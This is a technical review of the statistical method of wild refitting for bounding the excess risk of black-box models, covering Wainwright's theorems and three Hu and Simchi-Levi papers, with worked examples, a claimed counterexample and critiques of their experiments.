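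Wainwright also plots the two parts of $B(\rho)$ for this problem and for an approximate form of kernel regression, and the curves cross as the theory predicts. The legend gives the upper curve as $\max\{r,W_n(r)/r\}$, without the factor 2 that the derivation requires. In the running example, leaving out the 2 would turn the bound of 0.020 into an estimate of 0.005.

The last group of experiments uses a plug-and-play method to remove noise from photographs. A deep network trained on a large image collection supplies the penalty, and the user must choose a smoothing parameter. Wainwright compared noise scales of 1.0, 1.15 and 1.30 on one representative image for each of three kinds of noise.

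| Noise | Scale that gave an upper bound | Smoothing chosen with that scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.15 | same error as the oracle's choice |
| Student's $t$ with 6 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 1.30 | best of the three scales |
| Much stronger in a central band | 1.30 | best of the three, but short of the oracle when the noise was strong |

A scale of 1.0 underestimated the true error. With heavy-tailed noise the underestimate was severe, and for some smoothing parameters the estimated error was negative, which is impossible for a mean squared error. Neither theorem applies to these methods, because they add a penalty to the training error and the penalty comes from a network. The results are evidence that the recipe can work well outside its theory.

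### Where the sufficient scale comes from

In all these experiments, Wainwright knew the true error and could plot the estimates against it to see which scale was large enough. A user with real data cannot do this, because the true error is unknown. The scales that sufficed, 1.15 and 1.30, also differ from those Theorem 1 prescribes. The theorem sets $\rho$ by how far the refit must move from the original fit, which gives a value of at least 2 in the running example.

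The linear example suggests why the required scale differs from problem to problem. In expectation, the wild optimism matches the true optimism when

$$\rho=\frac{1}{1-d/n}.$$

This is 1.005 for 50 features, 1.15 when the model has about 13% as many parameters as observations, and 1.30 at about 23%. The same algebra explains why the estimates can be negative. At $\rho=1$ the expected estimate of the excess risk is $\frac dn\big(1-\frac{2d}n\big)$, which is negative once $d$ exceeds half of $n$. A model that large reproduces most of the noise, as does a denoiser with too little smoothing.

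A user who knew $d$ could correct the scale with this formula, but a black box has no $d$ to insert. The training error cannot replace $d$ unless the noise variance is known, because a small training error may mean either that there is little noise or that the model has fitted the noise.

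## Wild refitting beyond squared loss and fixed inputs, 2025 to 2026

Wainwright's theorems cover squared loss at the training inputs, and each refit uses all $n$ observations. Haichen Hu and David Simchi-Levi of MIT have relaxed these limits in three papers. Their September 2025 paper allows Bregman losses. The November 2025 paper allows other convex losses and skewed noise. The March 2026 paper uses squared loss but covers fresh inputs, and its method refits only on small subsamples.

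### Bregman losses

A Bregman loss is the gap between a convex function $\phi$, called the potential, and its tangent line:

$$D_\phi(y,z)=\phi(y)-\phi(z)-\phi'(z)(y-z).$$

The potential $u^2$ gives squared loss, and $u\log u-u$ gives the loss of Poisson regression, which statisticians use for counts. For every Bregman loss the best prediction is the mean response, so $f^*$ and the noise $w_i$ keep their meaning. The optimism identity also carries over:

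$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nD_\phi\big(f^*(x_i),\hat f(x_i)\big)=\big[R_n(\hat f)-R_n(f^*)\big]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nw_i\big(\phi'(\hat f(x_i))-\phi'(f^*(x_i))\big).$$

The left-hand side is the excess risk over $f^*$. The noise now multiplies a difference in $\phi'$ instead of a difference in predictions. Hu and Simchi-Levi therefore perturb the derivative. Their wild response $y_i^\diamond$ solves

$$\phi'(y_i^\diamond)=\phi'(\hat f(x_i))-\rho\,\varepsilon_i\tilde w_i,$$

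where $\tilde w_i$ is the residual. They argue that the derivative dictates how the loss changes, so perturbing it gives more precise control. For squared loss this is Wainwright's recipe.

A short calculation shows that Bregman losses do not need this step. Suppose the user adds $\rho\,\varepsilon_i\tilde w_i$ to the fitted value itself, as Wainwright does. Up to a constant, the training loss of $f$ on these responses is

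$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nD_\phi\big(\hat f(x_i),f(x_i)\big)-\frac\rho n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\tilde w_i\big(\phi'(f(x_i))-\phi'(\hat f(x_i))\big).$$

This has the same form as for squared loss, so the refit again attains the supremum over its own ball exactly. Perturbing the derivative yields only an inequality, and it can also push the refit in one direction. In a group of 200 counts with mean 10 and Poisson noise, for example, a typical residual is 3.2. With $\rho=0.1$, the derivative version turns a fitted value of 10 into 13.8 or 7.3, which average 10.5. The refit therefore moves up by about 0.5, although $\hat f$ is typically within 0.22 of the truth, and a larger group would not reduce this shift. Perturbing the response by a similar amount, which takes $\rho=1$, gives 13.2 or 6.8, which average 10. The derivative version has the practical advantage that every wild response stays positive,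 as software for counts may require.

### What the curvature constants do

Hu and Simchi-Levi assume that the second derivative of $\phi$ lies between two positive constants, $\alpha\le\phi''\le\beta$. The upper bound makes $\phi$ smooth, and the lower bound makes it strongly convex. The loss therefore lies between two multiples of squared distance, so the proof can use a version of the triangle inequality with an extra factor $\sqrt{\beta/\alpha}$.

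These constants make the bound larger in several places. The refit must be at distance $3\sqrt{\beta/\alpha}\,r$ from $\hat f$, where $r$ is the bound on the estimation error. The deviation term contains the factor $\max(\beta^{3/2},\beta^2)/\min(\alpha^{3/2},\alpha)$. One of the paper's examples is a loss for predicted probabilities, with potential $-\sqrt p-\sqrt{1-p}$. If the probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, the paper's formulas give $\alpha=1.4$ and $\beta=500$. The required distance is then $56r$, and the factor in the deviation term is about 177,000.

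The wild optimism itself also suffers. Its definition in this paper combines three average losses with the weights $\beta/\rho$, $\beta/\rho$ and $-\alpha^2/(\beta\rho)$. They combine into a simple correlation only if $\alpha=\beta$, that is, for squared loss. Otherwise the curvature limits imply

$$\text{wild optimism}\ \ge\ \frac\rho2\Big(1-\frac\alpha\beta\Big)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde w_i^2.$$

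For $\beta=2\alpha$ and $\rho=1$, this is a quarter of the average squared residual. At a fixed noise scale, it does not shrink as $n$ grows, even for a very simple class.

### The training loss in the September theorem

Theorem 5.2 of the September paper bounds the excess risk by the sum of the training loss $R_n(\hat f)$, the wild optimism, the pilot error and a deviation term. The exact identity has $R_n(\hat f)-R_n(f^*)$ in place of the training loss. The proof drops $R_n(f^*)$, the loss due to noise alone, because the user does not know it.

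This makes the bound far too large whenever there is noise. In the running example, the training loss is 0.995 and the true excess risk is 0.005, so this term alone is about 200 times too large. More data does not help, because the training loss tends to the noise variance, 1. If $f^*$ belongs to the class, $R_n(\hat f)-R_n(f^*)$ is zero or negative, so both terms can be dropped together, as the November paper does.

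The abstract describes the method as covering penalised training, but the theory replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the fitted values. Bounding the radius also requires a version of non-expansiveness, and the condition on $t$ becomes $t>6w_{\max}\beta^{3/2}/\alpha$, compared with $t>6w_{\max}$ for squared loss. Hu and Simchi-Levi suggest computing the wild complexity by linear optimisation instead of refitting, but they assume that $\phi'$ maps a convex set of fitted values to a convex set, which is not generally true. For Poisson loss, $\phi'$ is the logarithm, which maps the straight segment from $(1,1)$ to $(2,4)$ to a curve.

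They also leave control of the pilot error as an open question.

### General convex losses

The November paper covers losses $\ell(y,z)$ whose second derivative in the prediction $z$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Write $\ell'$ for the first derivative in $z$. The role of the noise now falls to

$$g_i=\ell'\big(y_i,f^*(x_i)\big),$$

which has mean zero because $f^*$ minimises the expected loss. For squared loss it is $-2w_i$. Smoothness bounds the excess risk by $\frac\beta2\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2$, and strong convexity bounds $\frac\alpha2\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2$ by the terms in braces below. Therefore

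$$\text{excess risk}\le\frac\beta\alpha\Big\{R_n(\hat f)-R_n(f^*)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ng_i\big(\hat f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)\Big\}.$$

For squared loss, $\beta/\alpha=1$ and the bound reduces to the optimism identity. For logistic loss with predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, $\beta/\alpha$ is about 25, which makes the bound larger by that factor, before counting any other source of looseness.

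Perturbing the derivative is a natural choice here. With $\tilde g_i=\ell'(y_i,\tilde f(x_i))$ for a pilot $\tilde f$, the user picks the wild response so that $\ell'(y_i^\diamond,\hat f(x_i))=-2\rho\,\varepsilon_i\tilde g_i$. By smoothness, the loss of any $f$ on this response is at most

$$\ell\big(y_i^\diamond,\hat f(x_i)\big)-2\rho\,\varepsilon_i\tilde g_i\big(f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)\big)+\frac\beta2\big(f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)\big)^2.$$

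Let $R^\diamond$ be the average loss on the wild responses. No $f$ has a smaller $R^\diamond$ than the refit $f_\rho^\diamond$, so every $f$ in the class that is no further from $\hat f$ than the refit satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\tilde g_i\big(f(x_i)-\hat f(x_i)\big)\le\frac{\beta}{4\rho}\,r_\rho^2+\frac{R^\diamond(\hat f)-R^\diamond(f_\rho^\diamond)}{2\rho}.$$

The right-hand side is the new wild optimism, which the user can compute from the refit if $\beta$ is known. It exceeds the refit's correlation with the signs by at most $(\beta-\alpha)r_\rho^2/(4\rho)$, which vanishes as the refit approaches $\hat f$. This definition clearly improves on the September one.

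For classification, these wild responses need not be valid labels. If the model predicts a probability of 0.9 and the true label is 0, the wild response under logistic loss with $\rho=\frac12$ is 0 or 1.8. A training routine that accepts only the labels 0 and 1 cannot use 1.8, so the black-box procedure must accept arbitrary real-valued targets.

### The second refit

Skewed noise, unlike symmetric noise, cannot be written as its size times an independent random sign. If the noise is 9 with probability 0.1 and $-1$ otherwise, flipping signs at random produces values of $-9$, which never occur. The standard remedy is to subtract an independent copy $g_i'$ from each $g_i$, since $g_i-g_i'$ is always symmetric. The supremum over the ball then splits into two, one for functions that correlate with the signed derivatives and one for functions that correlate with their negatives.

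Hu and Simchi-Levi compute one supremum with each refit, using $+2\rho_2\varepsilon_i\tilde g_i$ on the right of the second equation. They call this doubly wild refitting and consider both directions necessary. But once the data are fixed, reversing all the signs turns one supremum into the other, so the two have the same distribution and the same average over the signs. Doubling the result of a single refit would therefore serve the same purpose up to random fluctuation. Wainwright accepts this factor of two for asymmetric noise. The second refit is better understood as an extra draw of the signs, which may make the estimate steadier.

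Theorem 5.2 of this paper takes a radius $r$ at least as large as the estimation error, and the noise scales at which both refits land at distance $2r$ from $\hat f$. It assumes that the $g_i$ are sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma_g$, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with that standard deviation. With probability at least $1-6e^{-t^2}$, the excess risk is at most $\beta/\alpha$ times the sum of $R_n(\hat f)-R_n(f^*)$, the two wild optimisms and two pilot errors, plus

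$$\Big[\big(3\sqrt{\log n}+9\big)r+a\Big]\frac{2\sqrt2\,\beta\sigma_gt}{\alpha\sqrt n},$$

where $a$ is again the distance from the best predictor in the class to $f^*$.

In the running example, suppose the user knows that $r=0.071$. The two wild optimisms add up to 0.04, the pilot errors add up to 0.003, and the deviation term is 0.16 at 95% confidence. The bound is 0.20, which is about 40 times the true value and about twice the bound of 0.09 from Wainwright's theorem for squared loss.

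The paper also bounds the pilot error. If the pilot is within $M$ of $f^*$ and the derivatives at the pilot have a standard deviation of at least $\tau$ at each input, the pilot error is at most of order $\beta M/\tau$ times the wild optimism. Hu and Simchi-Levi say that this result is for a sufficiently rich class. If functions near $\hat f$ can take any values at the training inputs, the suprema that define the pilot error and the wild optimism each equal the radius times the root mean square of a vector, so their ratio is the ratio of the two root mean squares. But a class this rich fits every response exactly, and under squared loss its fixed-design excess risk is the average squared noise, so no valid bound can be small in this case. The theorem also assumes a pilot trained beforehand, while the paper recommends using $\hat f$ as its own pilot in practice. If the model interpolates,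 the wild optimism is then zero.

### Refitting on subsamples

Interleaved resampling and refitting, from March 2026, is meant for models that take too much computation to retrain in full. The user computes the residuals and draws one set of signs for the whole sample. In each of $K$ rounds, the user draws $m=n^\gamma$ observations without replacement, for some $\gamma$ below 1, and refits the model on them twice, once with the signs as drawn and once with the signs reversed. The final estimate averages the wild optimisms over the rounds. Hu and Simchi-Levi compare the refitting to fine-tuning a language model, which takes far less computation than the original training.

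A smaller sample is easier to overfit, so the refits exaggerate the optimism. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.6$, each subsample has 251 observations. In the running example, the wild optimism at $\rho=1$ is about $50/251=0.2$, 40 times the true optimism of 0.005. A noise scale of about 0.025 would correct this, but finding that value requires knowing how the error of this class depends on the sample size.

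The theorem instead sets the noise scale by distance, as Wainwright's does, and adds a price for the sampling. If the noise is at most $\tau$ in size, one of its remainder terms is

$$32\,r\tau\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{K}}.$$

With $r=0.071$, $\tau=4$, 30 rounds and 95% confidence, this term is 4.7, and the bound for fresh inputs multiplies it by at least 4. Reducing it to 0.005 in that bound would take more than a billion rounds, whereas a single full refit uses 10,000 observations. The actual sampling error is smaller than this term, so the user could stop much earlier in practice but would lose the guarantee.

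### The guarantee for fresh inputs

Theorem 5.1 of the March paper is, by its account, the first random-design bound for wild refitting. Let the inputs lie in the unit interval, with a density between $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$. With probability at least $1-6\delta$, the excess risk is at most

$$\frac{4q_{\max}}{q_{\min}}\Big(\text{wild optimism}+\text{pilot error}+\text{deviation}\Big)+C\,\frac{q_{\max}}{q_{\min}}\cdot\frac{\log n\,(\log\log n)\log(1/\delta)}{n^{1-1/(2v)}}.$$

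The exponent $v$ comes from an assumption about the function class. Any square-integrable function on the interval is a sum of waves, and its Fourier coefficient $c_k(f)$ is the weight of the wave that completes $k$ cycles. The assumption is that some $v>\frac12$ and $M$ satisfy

$$|c_k(f)|\le\frac{M}{|k|^v}\quad\text{for every } f\in F\text{ and every } k\ne0.$$

Hu and Simchi-Levi argue that this condition is mild and leaves the procedure a black box. Square integrability forces the squared coefficients to have a finite sum, which for a power law means $v>\frac12$. The condition also allows discontinuous functions, and they cite results that common neural networks satisfy it. They show that at $v=1$ no finite number of balls covers the class when distance is the largest difference between two functions, so some classical entropy arguments do not apply.

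The argument from square integrability is a heuristic, as they say. A function with coefficients $1/j$ at the frequencies $2^j$ is square-integrable and satisfies the condition for no $v$. More importantly, the assumption demands one $v$ and one $M$ for the whole class. This is an entropy exponent in different notation. Waves above frequency $N$ contribute at most a constant times $N^{1-2v}$ to the mean square of a function, so about $\varepsilon^{-2/(2v-1)}$ coefficients describe it to accuracy $\varepsilon$. The entropy exponent in root mean square distance is therefore $p=2/(2v-1)$, and the classical squared critical radius has the rate

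$$n^{-2/(2+p)}=n^{-(1-1/(2v))}.$$

The last term in the theorem has exactly this rate because the proof replaces the class with a surrogate, its lowest $N=n^{1/(2v)}$ frequencies, and bounds the surrogate's critical radius through its VC dimension. For $v=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, the surrogate has a VC dimension of up to 802 and a squared critical radius of up to 0.2. For $v>1$, where $p<2$, the older theory gives ERM this rate without refitting.

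### A counterexample

The random-design theorem is false as stated for $v\le1$, the paper's main case. Its key lemma is that if two members of the class nearly agree at the training inputs, they also nearly agree on average over fresh inputs. But the constant function 1 agrees at every training input with a function made of narrow spikes that equals 1 at those inputs and 0 almost everywhere else, and the mean squared difference between the two is about 1.

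Both functions belong to the class, because the constant has no waves and the coefficients of the spikes shrink as the spikes become narrower. For $v=0.75$, $M=1$ and $n=10{,}000$, spikes that are $3\times10^{-15}$ wide on each side are narrow enough. Hu and Simchi-Levi build the same spikes to bound the pilot error for $v<1$, and another of their constructions works at $v=1$. The proof wrongly bounds the high frequencies at the training inputs by their average over the whole interval, which is tiny for spikes.

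The theorem fails along with the lemma. Suppose $f^*=0$ and the training procedure returns a function that equals $y_i$ at each training input and 1,000 almost everywhere else. This function belongs to the class and fits the data perfectly, so it is an ERM, but its excess risk is about a million. The right-hand side of the bound depends only on the training inputs and on constants fixed in advance, so replacing 1,000 with another value does not change it. The lemma that transfers distances from the full sample to the subsamples fails in the same way for a function with spikes only at the subsample points.

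Real training procedures rarely produce such spikes, but ruling them out requires a further assumption about the class. For $v>1$ the functions are continuous with a known modulus, so spikes are impossible. Hu and Simchi-Levi describe that regime as "squarely within the scope of more traditional statistical learning theory".

### Network norms and the other assumptions

For a ReLU network, $M$ is the product of the layers' operator norms, where the operator norm is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. Classical generalisation bounds for neural networks already use such products to measure complexity. Ten layers with operator norm 2 give $M=1{,}024$. The theorem states that its constant $C$ depends only on $v$, but the proof contains $M^2$, which is about a million in this example. Hu and Simchi-Levi reply that practitioners often use spectral normalisation, which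 keeps the norms near 1. But spectral normalisation restricts training, so a user who relies on it knows something about the class.

They also quote a bound with $v=2$ for ReLU networks with one input. On the unit interval this bound fails even for $f(x)=x$, whose Fourier coefficients have size $1/(2\pi|k|)$ because $f(0)\neq f(1)$. Networks therefore generally have $v=1$, and the theorem needs repair in that case.

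With $d$ inputs the theorem requires $v>d/2$. The paper's result for transformers gives $v=1$, which is enough only for a single input. The constant in that result is also very large, about $3\times10^{37}$ for a transformer with five layers, five tokens of 32 numbers each, weight matrices of norm 1 and a smoothing constant of $10^{-5}$ in the normalisation layers.

The remaining assumptions exclude several cases that wild refitting was meant to handle. The noise must be bounded and independent of the input, so its size cannot vary across inputs. The true function must belong to the class, so there is no approximation error. The bound is also proportional to the density ratio $q_{\max}/q_{\min}$, which can be large. If 99% of inputs fall evenly in a tenth of the interval and the rest fall evenly elsewhere, the ratio is about 890 and the factor in front of the wild optimism is about 3,600.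 Text inputs have no density, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many inputs of any given length.

### Four experiments

The two 2025 papers contain no experiments. The March paper has four, all run on a laptop with simulated data.

| True function | Model | Noise | $n$ | Observations per refit | Rounds | Noise scales tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine curve, one input | Network with two hidden layers | Gaussian | 500–4,000 | 41–144 | 30 | 0.1–5 |
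| Three steps, one input | Random forest | Gaussian | 1,000–20,000 | 31–141 | 20 | 0.05–0.4 |
| Five inputs, with a jump | Five-layer transformer | Gaussian | 2,000–8,000 | 95–219 | 10 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Five inputs, continuous | Seven-layer network | Student's $t$ with 3 degrees of freedom | 2,000–8,000 | 95–219 | 10 | 0.05–1 |

Hu and Simchi-Levi estimated the true excess risk from 10,000 fresh observations and compared it with the average wild optimism, leaving out the pilot error, the deviation terms and the density ratio. They report that with a suitable noise scale, the wild optimism gave a tight upper bound in the one-input tests and followed the true excess risk closely in the others. One noise scale also worked for all rounds, so a user would need to tune it only once.

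The need to choose a noise scale $\rho$ weakens this evidence. In a linear model the wild optimism is proportional to $\rho$, so noise scales from 0.1 to 5 produce estimates that span a factor of 50. One of them is likely to be close to the true excess risk, but identifying it requires knowing that risk. The transformer has more than 20,000 parameters in its attention layers alone and is refitted on at most 219 observations. If such a refit reproduces its wild responses exactly, its wild optimism is just $\rho$ times the average squared residual, which does not measure how well the original model generalises. Hu and Simchi-Levi list the manual choice of $\rho$ as a limitation.

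None of the tests satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Gaussian and Student's $t$ noise are unbounded, and a random forest averages many trees instead of minimising the training error. In both problems with five inputs, the coefficients of the true function decay no faster than $1/|k|$ in some directions, while the theorem requires decay with an exponent above 2.5. Like Wainwright's experiments with photographs, the tests are therefore evidence about how the recipe performs outside the theorem's assumptions.

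### Deep networks and language models

The September paper calls the method "directly applicable to deep neural network training and LLM fine-tuning". The other two papers also present large models as the main motivation. The largest neural network experiment used 8,000 observations, and no experiment used a language model or a model trained on real data.

The theory does not cover language models either. All three papers assume that a prediction is a single number, whereas a language model predicts a probability for every token in its vocabulary. They treat the noise in different responses as independent, but neighbouring tokens in a document depend on each other. Like Wainwright's, their theorems assume that training reaches the exact minimum, and training of large models usually stops well short of it.

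Subsampling is also difficult to use at large scale. With ten trillion training tokens and $\gamma=0.6$, each refit would use about 63 million tokens. A large model trained from scratch on so little text would be far worse than the original and could probably memorise much of it. Starting each refit from the original weights would avoid this, but the proof requires each refit to use the same training procedure as the original model.

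In both 2025 papers, Hu and Simchi-Levi listed tests on real trained models as future work. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test, a reply to any of the three papers, or a further variant of the method.
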